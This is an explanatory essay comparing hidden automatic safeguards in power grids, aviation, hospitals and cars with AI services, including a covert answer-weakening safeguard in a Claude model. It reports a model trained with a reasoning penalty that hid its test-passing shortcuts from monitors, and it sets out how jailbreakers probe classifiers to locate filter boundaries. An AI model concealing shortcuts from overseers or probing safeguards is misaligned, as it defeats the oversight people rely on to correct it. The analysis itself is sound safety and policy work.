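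Once Southern California Edison and the state's grid operator knew what to look for, they found more of these losses, bringing the total to eleven by May 2017, including four on the day of the fire. In one later simulation, a single fault could push the voltage below 90 percent of normal at inverters supplying about 7,200 MW. If all of them had shut down for several minutes, the grid's frequency would have fallen far enough to trigger automatic power cuts to customers. NERC considered this very unlikely because inverters generally paused at low voltage instead of shutting down, and the simulated grid could handle the loss if they recovered quickly. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 50 percent left very few inverters affected.

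The simulation software could not model the mistaken frequency readings. NERC assumed that new settings would eliminate the problem, and the manufacturer agreed to make its inverters wait five seconds before shutting down for low frequency. The voltage problem was harder to fix. At least one manufacturer said that 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to keep supplying current through a voltage dip.

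*Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, by WECC, which oversees reliability on the western grid, covers four more losses in 2024. The largest, 1,046 MW of solar and wind, followed a fault that the grid's protection had again cleared correctly.

### Three voltage dips in Virginia

On 10 July 2024 the grid lost demand instead of supply. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the event without naming the state, but the grid operator PJM places it in the area of Dominion, the utility that serves northern Virginia's dense cluster of data centres.

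A lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line at about 7 p.m. Automatic equipment switched the line off, then tried three times from each end to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves. This one was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. In 82 seconds, nearby customers had six voltage dips to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

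Data centres protect their computers from voltage dips with uninterruptible power supplies, most of which switch to batteries and return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some designs use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead, and staff usually have to return those to the grid by hand. Many data centres also had a counter that moved the whole site to backup power after a certain number of dips in a given period, typically three in one minute. The site then stayed on backup power until someone reconnected it.

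The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW disconnected from the grid. The first three dips had lasted a total of 166 milliseconds, but the load stayed disconnected for hours. In total, about 1,500 MW disconnected, all of it at data centres and none of it through the utility's equipment. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators brought voltage back to normal by switching off some of the equipment that supports it. No serious harm resulted, but NERC noted that operators had not anticipated the loss and that planners had traditionally prepared for losing large generators, not large customers.

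The counter is a sensible precaution for one building, since three dips in a minute suggest more are coming. The utility's reconnection attempts were normal practice. If the third dip had come more than a minute after the first, a counter with the typical setting would not have triggered on it. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong but that nobody had coordinated the two schemes. The transfer looked like a success inside each data centre, so the owners had little reason to report it.

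A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* reports that data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power after another correctly cleared fault. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group, using 1,099 MW, to switch as well, showing that one group's protection could set off another's. Total demand on PJM's system fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4 percent. Operators brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes.

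### What disconnections did in the Iberian blackout

That kind of chain reaction went much further in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Digital Substation reports that both countries lost their entire mainland supply, more than 31,000 MW, in about 90 seconds. Restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

In March 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published a 49-member panel's findings on the 2025 Iberian blackout. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in generators' output and disconnections. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the panel considered the inability to control high voltage a key factor.

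Protective disconnections turned the voltage problem into a collapse. Generators have to disconnect if voltage rises too far, or their equipment may be damaged. But a generator that was helping to hold the voltage down stops doing so when it disconnects, and the lines, now carrying less power, tend to push the voltage up further. Each disconnection therefore made the next more likely. Automatic schemes also cut off customers to support the frequency, but they could not stop the collapse.

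The voltage was already poorly controlled before the cascade began, so the disconnections did not create the original weakness. More tolerant settings might have given operators some time, but operators would still have needed a way to lower the voltage. The blackout is therefore weaker evidence than Blue Cut or Virginia that undisclosed settings are dangerous.

Small solar installations come closest to those cases. According to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, manufacturers' data showed that many small inverters shut down because of high voltage during certain periods that day. Such inverters can be sensitive to high local voltage even when the transmission grid is within its limits, so an operator watching only the transmission grid could miss the cause. Even the investigating panel struggled to find out what equipment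 had done. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that information from several Spanish distributors and generating companies was late or missing, while Portugal and France supplied theirs promptly.

### Disclosure rules for grid equipment in 2026

North American rules for inverters began as voluntary guidance and became mandatory standards, and the rules for data centres are following the same path. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued on 4 May, advised grid companies to collect the settings of backup power supplies and protective devices used by data centres and similar customers, along with the voltage and timing at which a site would reconnect. It also advised them to include this behaviour in their models, install fault recorders and repeat their studies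 when settings change. Companies had to reply to the alert, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring its advice.

Texas has gone further. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*, reported that the state regulator approved requirements in July for staying connected through disturbances, which took effect on 1 August. Savalia explains that where a site's settings are in doubt, the Texas grid operator tells planners to assume that the site will disconnect and not return if voltage stays below 75 percent of normal for 20 milliseconds. All six dips in Virginia were deeper and longer than that. The assumption would have overstated how early the load left, but it would have warned planners of a large loss. It also gives owners a reason to disclose what their equipment can do.

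On 16 July 2026, FERC, the US federal energy regulator, gave NERC until the end of the year to propose mandatory standards (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The draft had passed its final ballot by October (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026), and NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). PJM's proposal is meant to keep data centres connected during disturbances (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). NERC's first standards will not set minimum requirements for this, and PJM expects those in 2027.

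The draft standards apply to sites of 50 MW or more, connected at 100 kilovolts or above. In May, NERC was considering a threshold of 20 MW. A size limit spares small operators the paperwork, but it applies to each site separately. Forty data centres of 40 MW each would all be exempt, and if they shared a counter setting, they could drop 1,600 MW together, more than the grid lost in July 2024.

Disclosure by data centres would also solve only half of the coordination problem in Virginia. To set a dip counter sensibly, an engineer has to know how often and how quickly the utility will try to reconnect a faulty line. Savalia therefore asks utilities to publish their reconnection sequences for the lines that supply data centres.

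## Safeguards hidden from the users of AI services

Data centres and utilities can share their protective settings because neither wants the grid to fail. An AI company can't assume that all its users share its aims, and explaining exactly what its safety filters catch would also help people trying to get past them. Aircraft manufacturers never had this reason to withhold information. Anthropic cited it in June 2026, when it explained why it had launched a model that would weaken some of its answers without notifying the users affected.

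### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page safety document, describes classifiers, automated filters that look for requests on risky subjects. Three of these subjects were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). When a classifier flagged a request on one of these three subjects in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered it and the user saw a notice.

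Anthropic treated requests about frontier development, which means building the most advanced language models, differently. Under the original system card, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic's examples of what it would cover were pipelines for the first stage of training, systems that spread training over many computers, and AI chip design. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. It has since rewritten that part of the system card, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original.

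Anthropic listed three methods it might use:

- Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, so the model answers a slightly different request from the one the user typed.
- A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its output in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts or adds a small number of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while leaving the rest alone.

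With any of these, the user gets an answer under Fable's name and has no sign that it could have been better.

The company said it worried that Fable would speed up other AI developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a ban does little to stop people willing to break it.

It is also hard to weaken a model in one area without affecting others. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. It says that the version it launched did not increase the model's apparent distress, but this does not rule out effects on its reasoning about other subjects.

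Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, but it did not tell users when the safeguard acted. The disclosure was also easy to miss. The launch post listed the three visible categories but omitted the fourth, and it promised that users would be informed of every fallback. The promise was literally true, because the hidden safeguard did not fall back to another model. But anyone who read only the post would reasonably have concluded that users would always be told when a safeguard limited Fable's responses.

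### Anthropic's case for silence

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

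Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) helps explain how a filter's visibility affects false positives. The company deliberately sets its cybersecurity filters to catch some requests that are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", a user who gets slightly past the filter still reaches only harmless material. A filter that attackers cannot easily probe needs a smaller margin, so it can block fewer legitimate users.

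Attackers probing safeguards are a real threat. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a technique from the UK's AI Security Institute that has defeated Anthropic's classifiers. The technique repeatedly changes a prompt based on whether the classifier flagged the last version. Without that signal, an attacker has to judge whether each answer is worse than it should be.

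Hiding a filter's effects can slow down an attacker who wants to find where the filter starts to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker can vary a request in 1,000 steps from clearly innocent to clearly forbidden. If every block is visible, the attacker can halve the range with each try and find the boundary in about ten requests. If the filter instead silently lowers the success rate from 80 percent to 60 percent, the attacker needs about 80 graded tasks to measure the normal rate and another 80 for each of the ten halvings, or nearly 900 in all, and may still get some halvings wrong. That would deter many individuals, but a rival AI company could run that many.

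One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* thought that a Chinese lab would learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours and then treat them like refusals. Another replied that a lab that had never seen the model at full strength might struggle to recognise them. Much depends on whether the lab can get a reliable baseline, perhaps from similar tasks that do not trigger the filter.

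The essay also raises the question of why, if silence makes a safeguard more robust, Anthropic used it for frontier development and not for cyberattacks or biological weapons, where misuse seems more dangerous. The visible filters for those areas may have been closer to ready. Anthropic had doubled its cybersecurity safeguards staff in the month before launch. In its statement, it also stressed that robust filters take time, which suggests that it relied on silence partly because the visible filters for frontier development were unfinished.

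### What 0.03 percent means for users

A safeguard that flags 0.03 percent of requests flags 300 in a million. Suppose that 30 of those are false positives, and that Fable gives poor answers to 5 percent of all requests for ordinary reasons. About 50,000 users then get a poor answer for ordinary reasons, alongside the 30 who were wrongly flagged. No one in either group can tell a weakened answer from an ordinary error, and some of the 50,000 may blame a safeguard that never acted.

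As with MCAS, the tiny average also doesn't show how much the safeguard could affect a particular customer. If the million requests came evenly from 1,000 organizations and all 300 flagged requests came from one of them, the safeguard would weaken 30 percent of that organization's answers. The real share was probably lower, since organizations that build AI models are likely to send more requests than most.

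*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes the problem from the perspective of a small software business. Ready's travel app uses AI models that Ready trained to rank results, work that might have counted as frontier research five years earlier. If Claude gives bad advice on a task like this, Claude may be confused, the problem may have no solution, or a hidden restriction may have taken effect. Each calls for a different response, and a developer who mistakes a restriction for confusion will reword the request, perhaps many times, when the sensible step is to use another model.

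### The objections and the reversal

Critics objected both to the restriction itself and to its secrecy. Two of their complaints would apply even if the restriction had been disclosed. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who said that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly.

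Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called Anthropic's reasons for the restriction legitimate, even if some were competitive, but considered the secrecy a serious mistake. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research too. Lambert, whose own work was building models, could no longer trust Fable to help with it.

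The most practical objection is that users can't report false positives they don't know about. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* credits user reports of mistaken blocks with making Anthropic's earlier filters more precise. If Anthropic had widened a hidden filter, outsiders might also have seen answers get worse without being able to tell why.

Biology offers a partial comparison. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic says it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company had cut those blocks by about 85 percent by August but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. This is weak evidence for the value of user reports, because Anthropic already knew it was blocking too much. But biologists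 could at least see in June that Fable was the wrong tool for them.

Secrecy also discouraged people whose work might never have triggered the safeguard. According to the essay, almost none of the safety researchers its author spoke to could tell whether their work would trigger it, which made them extremely hesitant to use Fable at all. The 0.03 percent estimate does not count requests that people decided not to send.

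Within two days, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests on frontier development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests on cybersecurity and biology already did. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

One reader of the essay soon saw such a fallback while using Fable to check the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8 did the job well, and the reader would not have known about the switch without the notice. The interruption did the reader little harm, but it shows how hard it would be to detect a change of model from the quality of one answer.

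### What users see now

Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June, three days after launch, because of US export controls, and restored access on 1 July. During the suspension, it trained a new cybersecurity classifier to block a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. The classifier stops that technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic said it would notify users of each block and that Opus 4.8 would answer instead.

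How directly users learn of a fallback depends on the product. According to the revised system card, Anthropic's own apps name the model that handled the request. Developers using the company's programming interface (API) get a refusal with a reason by default, but they can choose automatic fallback, in which case the response records the switch as data. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back automatically and emit an event for software to read.

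In the last two arrangements, the indication may reach only a developer or a program. If a company builds a tutoring service on Fable and its software ignores the record, students will read Opus answers without knowing it, even though Anthropic informed the company.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says in its introduction that Fable still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and that organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The executive summary of the September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives the same two fields as examples. Neither passage mentions frontier development, so it is unclear whether that safeguard still operates. Neither withdraws the June commitment to make it visible.

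### What fallbacks did to benchmark tests

Independent testers had trouble measuring Fable 5 even with visible fallbacks, because a score could combine the work of two models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some testers included Opus 4.8's answers, some counted every refusal as a failure, and some separated the tasks that Fable had completed alone. The table also includes Terminal-Bench, a coding test that Anthropic ran itself.

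| Test | Tasks flagged | Score with fallback | Score on another basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (economically useful tasks) | Not stated | 75.14% | 74.92%, refusals counted as failures |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), run by Vals AI | Not stated | 93.18% | 55.56%, refusals counted as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks) | About 35% | 22.0% | 22.8%, tasks Fable completed alone |
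| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% | 84.3% | 88.0%, Mythos 5 |

The choice of method hardly changed the Vals Index, but it moved Fable from second to 94th place on the science test. Opus 4.8 had answered the questions that earned roughly 38 of Fable's 93 percentage points on that test. A scientist choosing a model based on the higher score would have been judging Opus for about two-fifths of the correct answers.

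On Agents' Last Exam, Fable trailed its main rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by one point on the tasks it completed alone and by two on the full set. The switch to another model sometimes came in the middle of a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded it in a separate log event instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

The Terminal-Bench result suggests that fallback lowered Fable's score by more than the difference between the two models' averages would explain. Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7 percent. If the flagged trials had been typical and Opus had handled them at its usual rate, Fable's blended score would have been about 87 percent. The actual score was 84.3 percent, which implies a success rate of about 70 percent on the flagged trials, assuming that Fable matched Mythos on the rest. The flagged tasks may have been harder,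 or Opus may have done worse because it took over halfway through.

The hidden safeguard would have made this sorting impossible. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared the safeguard would stop academic researchers from benchmarking the model. A benchmark about training language models would have been especially vulnerable, because its questions would resemble the requests whose answers the safeguard was built to weaken.

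### Earlier hidden changes at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had already learned that announcing a policy does not prepare users for the moment it affects them. In September 2025, it said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen. Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o complained that its manner changed partway through a conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the routing applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked. Disclosing a switch only on request matches level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it helps only users who already suspect one.

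In February 2026, OpenAI began rerouting suspected cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the older GPT-5.2. Its cyber safety documentation described the rerouting and acknowledged that the filters could mistake legitimate work for misuse. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a notice, though OpenAI promised to add one to the other versions within days. Until then, developers using those versions could get the older model's answer to a legitimate request without an on-screen notice.

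In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. The system had reportedly been adding hidden terms for ethnicity and gender to users' prompts. Google paused the generation of images of people, and its senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan wrote that the company's tuning to show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Showing a range was a reasonable aim for a request such as "a doctor", but users who got a wrong picture could not find and remove the words that had caused it.

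### A training penalty that hid the evidence

Developers can also hide a problem from themselves. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a shortcut that passes a test without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

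Anyone who counted only the open admissions would have thought the correction was working. The penalty removed the sign of the fault but left much of the fault in place, whereas an autopilot can hide a fault by compensating for it. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Unlike in Fable's case, nobody meant to conceal anything, and the people at risk of being misled were the developers.

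### Hiding the rule and hiding the event

The comparison with aviation holds best for diagnosis. A Fable user who received a weakened answer could not have filed a useful complaint, just as the first Lion Air crew could not give the mechanics a useful report, because neither knew the one fact that connected the symptom to its cause.

The comparison is weaker partly because the two systems had different purposes. MCAS was supposed to help pilots and harmed them when a sensor failed. Fable's hidden safeguard was supposed to give certain users less help, so it disadvantaged them even when it worked as intended. Pilots also have no reason to trick an aircraft's safety systems, whereas some AI users do try to trick a filter. A person reading an answer usually has time to check it against another source, which the MAX crews did not have. This difference is smaller when an AI agent works alone for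 hours and nobody examines each step.

It makes sense to keep the detection rule secret, because knowing the exact threshold or the phrases that trigger a classifier would help an attacker a lot and a legitimate user only a little. Hiding the intervention itself is much harder to justify. A user who knows that Opus 4.8 wrote an answer can decide whether to accept it, try another tool or complain, without learning how the classifier works.

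A company cannot completely separate the two kinds of secrecy, because every notice reveals a little about the rule. In the example with 1,000 steps, ten notices were enough to locate the boundary. The company can make such a search harder by limiting repeated attempts or suspending accounts that keep probing. It could also delay the information, for example by telling a customer at the end of the month that filters had weakened 12 of its 40,000 answers. This would help an attacker adjusting one prompt at a time very little, but it would warn an honest customer to recheck important work.

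A company can also reveal the rule to outsiders without publishing it. Anthropic let researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its cybersecurity safeguards before and after the June update, and has promised designated government partners early access to future ones. Outside researchers could test a hidden safeguard in a similar way to check whether it affects only 0.03 percent of traffic and how many of those requests are harmless, but this would not help a user decide whether to trust a particular answer.

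## When operators are better off not being told

Many intensive care nurses would be better off with fewer signals, because each new alarm draws attention away from those already sounding. The AI companies' worry about attackers does not arise in a hospital, since a nurse has no reason to trick a patient monitor.

### Alarm overload in hospitals

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, cite measurements of about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, or one every 105 seconds on average, and sometimes as many as 1,503 per day. More than 80 percent of alarms in the studies they cite needed no clinical intervention. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* gives a range of 72 to 99 percent for earlier studies.

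These percentages probably overstate how many alarms are unnecessary. In *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) count an alarm as actionable only if staff intervene to stop the patient getting worse. If a nurse checks on a patient who turns out to be fine, or puts a sensor back in place, the alarm counts as non-actionable even though it may have been useful.

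Many alarms are false, though. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm for 461 intensive care patients over 31 days. There were 187 audible alarms per bed per day, and nearly seven times as many alarms when silent text messages were included. Specialists reviewed 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8 percent false. The paper also describes a patient's death, publicised in 2010. Repeated low-heart-rate alarms had preceded the patient's cardiac arrest, but nobody on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, the loss of sensitivity that comes from hearing too many alarms, had contributed to the death.

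Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the most severe alarms even when alarms are frequent. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish hospitals, about 85 percent of them for technical problems such as loose electrodes. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe clinical alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a milder one. With five extra alarms an hour, they confirmed milder alarms about one second later, while a similar delay for severe alarms was associated with 128 extra an hour. Busy hours also bring more patients and work, so the alarms may not have caused the whole delay.

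The evidence that removing alarms makes patients safer is much weaker than the evidence that there are too many alarms. Johansson and colleagues cite studies in which better thresholds and skin preparation cut heart-related alarms by 9 to 50 percent. But according to Klopfenstein and colleagues, nobody knows whether cutting non-actionable alarms reduces alarm fatigue. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications and found some reductions in noise and alarms, but no consistent benefit to patient safety.

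*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial on 18 hospital wards in Melbourne. The alarms were pressure pads that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets out of a bed or chair. Some wards cut back on the alarms and others tried to stop using them. In earlier research, 52 percent of such alarms were false, and nurses who were not already in the room took 65 seconds on average to respond. Hospital representatives had decided before the trial that the alarms would have to prevent at least two falls per 1,000 patient-days to be worth the money, staff time and lost sleep.

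Wards that reduced their use of alarms had an estimated 0.22 extra falls per 1,000 patient-days, and the upper confidence limit only just met the threshold of two. For wards that tried to stop using alarms, the estimate was 0.90 and the upper limit was 3.68, so the researchers could not rule out an unacceptable increase. Patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less, but they did not rate their sleep better overall. The trial supports reducing the use of these alarms more than eliminating them, though even that result is fragile because many wards missed their targets for alarm use.

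Filtering out brief alarms can delay the longer ones. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* describes a Kenyan neonatal unit where 87 percent of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding each alarm would have prevented nearly all of those, but it would also have delayed the other 72,000 or so alarms by half a minute each.

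### Alarms that require a response

In chemical plants and refineries, an alarm should require a response from the operator. An industry standard, ISA-18.2, makes this part of the definition of an alarm, and Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* advises that if the operator doesn't need to respond, "don't provide an alarm". Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) cites the case in *Why is alarm management an issue?* and advises that every alarm should have a defined response, with enough time for the operator to carry it out.

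Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites a benchmark from the engineering guide EEMUA 191 of no more than one alarm per operator every ten minutes on average in steady operation, or 72 in a 12-hour shift. Investigators at an Esso site once counted 8,500. A single intensive care patient with 820 alarms a day produces almost six times as many as the benchmark allows.

Airbus applies a similar principle to the panel above the pilots' heads, where lights come on only if something needs attention. Airbus' *A330neo cockpit* (2021) calls this the "dark cockpit". When all the lights are out, the aircraft is ready to fly. Pilots can check many systems at a glance because one lit button stands out.

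The FAA's guidance on cockpit alerts, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), likewise advises against alerting the crew to conditions they do not need to know about. The crew may not need an alert when one of several sensors fails, but they should get one when a system's only sensor fails.

An unlit warning light is reassuring only if it would have come on if something were wrong. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to look for single faults that could disable both a system and its alert. On Lion Air's 737 MAX, the AOA DISAGREE alert stayed off only because it did not work.

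The problem of too many alarms is a reason to limit how often a system alerts its operators. It is a much weaker reason not to disclose what the system does, since a paragraph in a manual does not interrupt anyone during an emergency. A dark cockpit, where lights stay off unless something needs attention, depends on disclosure because pilots have to learn beforehand what each light means and what to do when it comes on.

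### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control shows how much an automatic correction can help people who know little about it. The system compares where the driver is steering with how the car is actually turning. When the two differ too much, it brakes individual wheels, and often reduces engine power, to bring the car back towards the driver's intended path.

In 2010 Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, estimated that stability control cut the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by 49 percent and of a fatal multiple-vehicle crash by 20 percent. Farmer compared fatal crash rates per registered vehicle for versions of the same models with and without the system.

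The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimated in 2007 that stability control would prevent 34 percent of single-vehicle crashes in cars and 59 percent in sport utility vehicles. Its analysts also compared similar models, but they allowed for differences in how much people drove by using crashes that stability control could not have affected, such as being hit while stationary. For example, if cars without stability control had 200 single-vehicle crashes and 400 unaffected ones, while cars with it had 120 and 360, the ratio would fall from one-half to one-third. This would suggest that stability control prevents a third of single-vehicle crashes.

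Cars with stability control may have differed in other ways, such as age or the kind of person who bought them. Still, both methods found large reductions, and neither was limited to drivers who understood the system. Ordinary owners benefited without special training.

Shneiderman lists skid control on normal highways among the predictable tasks that suit a lot of automation and little human control. Stability control does not change the driver's job, which in a skid is still to steer where the car should go. But the system is disclosed to drivers, and US rules require a lamp that lights when it has malfunctioned. The rules let the manufacturer decide whether to signal that it is acting. This makes sense because a driver who knows the system has failed can slow down on a wet road, while another light would not help a driver who is already skidding.

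### The fighter that pulls itself up

The US Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters in 2014. When the system calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, credit it with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

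Auto GCAS's designers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because fighter pilots fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, and a system that put it first would keep interrupting them. Pilots would then switch the system off, and it would not prevent any collisions. Auto GCAS therefore acts only after the point when a human pilot would have pulled up. To avoid doing harm, it also runs hardware and software checks to make sure that a manoeuvre is safe.

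A rough calculation shows why such a late recovery has to be automatic. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. If its wings are level, a 5 g pull-up takes about 140 metres to stop the descent. A warning that gave the pilot two seconds to react would have to come 200 metres higher, where it would also sound during many deliberate dives.

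Knowing about Auto GCAS doesn't help a pilot who has blacked out, but it does help other pilots, partly because they can turn the system off. In one study that Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot thought that a single mistake by such a system would probably lead pilots to turn it off. A pilot who had never heard of Auto GCAS could easily fight a correct recovery or think it was a mistake.

Hobbs and Li also explain that operators come to trust a system as they see it behave the way they were told it would. The simple manoeuvre makes this easier, because a pilot can remember "roll level and pull" without knowing how the computer predicts a collision. Pilots also need to know the system's limits, since people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect. The Air Force can leave out most of the logic, but it would take a large risk if it didn't tell pilots that a system can take over the controls.

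### Knowing the remedy but not the cause

Some pilots and engineers think a crew needs to recognise what the aircraft is doing and know how to stop it, but does not need to know why. Boeing relied on this argument when it left MCAS out of the manual. After the crashes, Mac McClellan, a pilot and aviation journalist, argued similarly in Air Facts Journal that a malfunctioning MCAS is "no different than a trim runaway", which pilots have always trained for. The first defence is a button under the pilot's thumb, and three seconds is plenty of time to press it.

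The argument depends on three conditions: the symptom is distinctive, there is enough time to act, and one remedy works for every cause. A household carbon monoxide alarm meets all three. Its sound is distinctive, people usually have time to get out, and leaving the house is the right response whether the gas comes from a boiler or from a car in the garage. Explaining how boilers work would only slow people down.

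Steve Green, an airline pilot who replied to McClellan's article, gave reasons to doubt that a faulty MCAS met those conditions. Pilots could mistake its movements for those of speed trim, which often acts during the early climb. The first step for a runaway stabilizer also worked differently. Pilots are meant to hold the column firmly, which on Boeing airliners normally trips switches under the floor that stop the trim motor. MCAS bypassed those switches, so holding the column did not stop the motor.

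McClellan also acknowledged that pilots may have little time to react. In simulators, where pilots expect something to fail, McClellan had learned to keep a knee against the trim wheel to feel it move, but "nobody" does that in real flying. The argument also relies on pilots having trained for a runaway trim, and the pilots who replied had very different experience of that training. One had never practised a runaway trim in 40 years of simulator sessions, while another had done so several times. Green had never practised one in 737 training, and in more than 35 years of airline flying nobody had mentioned the need to slow down. These are a few pilots' recollections, but they suggest that "always trained" was too strong.

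The smoke on Southwest's flight from New Orleans came closer to meeting the conditions. It was unmistakable and the engine fire switch helped, although the crew had very little time.

A hidden function can also interfere with the remedy, as Automatic Thrust Restoration did on SAS flight 751. A designer who relies on a general procedure therefore has to check that the hidden function doesn't interfere with any of its steps. Mechanics also need to know the cause, as the first Lion Air flight showed.

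### What the successes share, and where braking fails

Stability control and Auto GCAS share four features that the original MCAS lacked when its vane failed.

| | Stability control | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS with a faulty vane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded authority | Brakes and engine power only, within the tyres' grip | One simple recovery | No limit on the total of repeated movements |
| Brief action | Usually over within seconds | Ends when the aircraft is clear of the ground | Continued as long as the reading stayed high |
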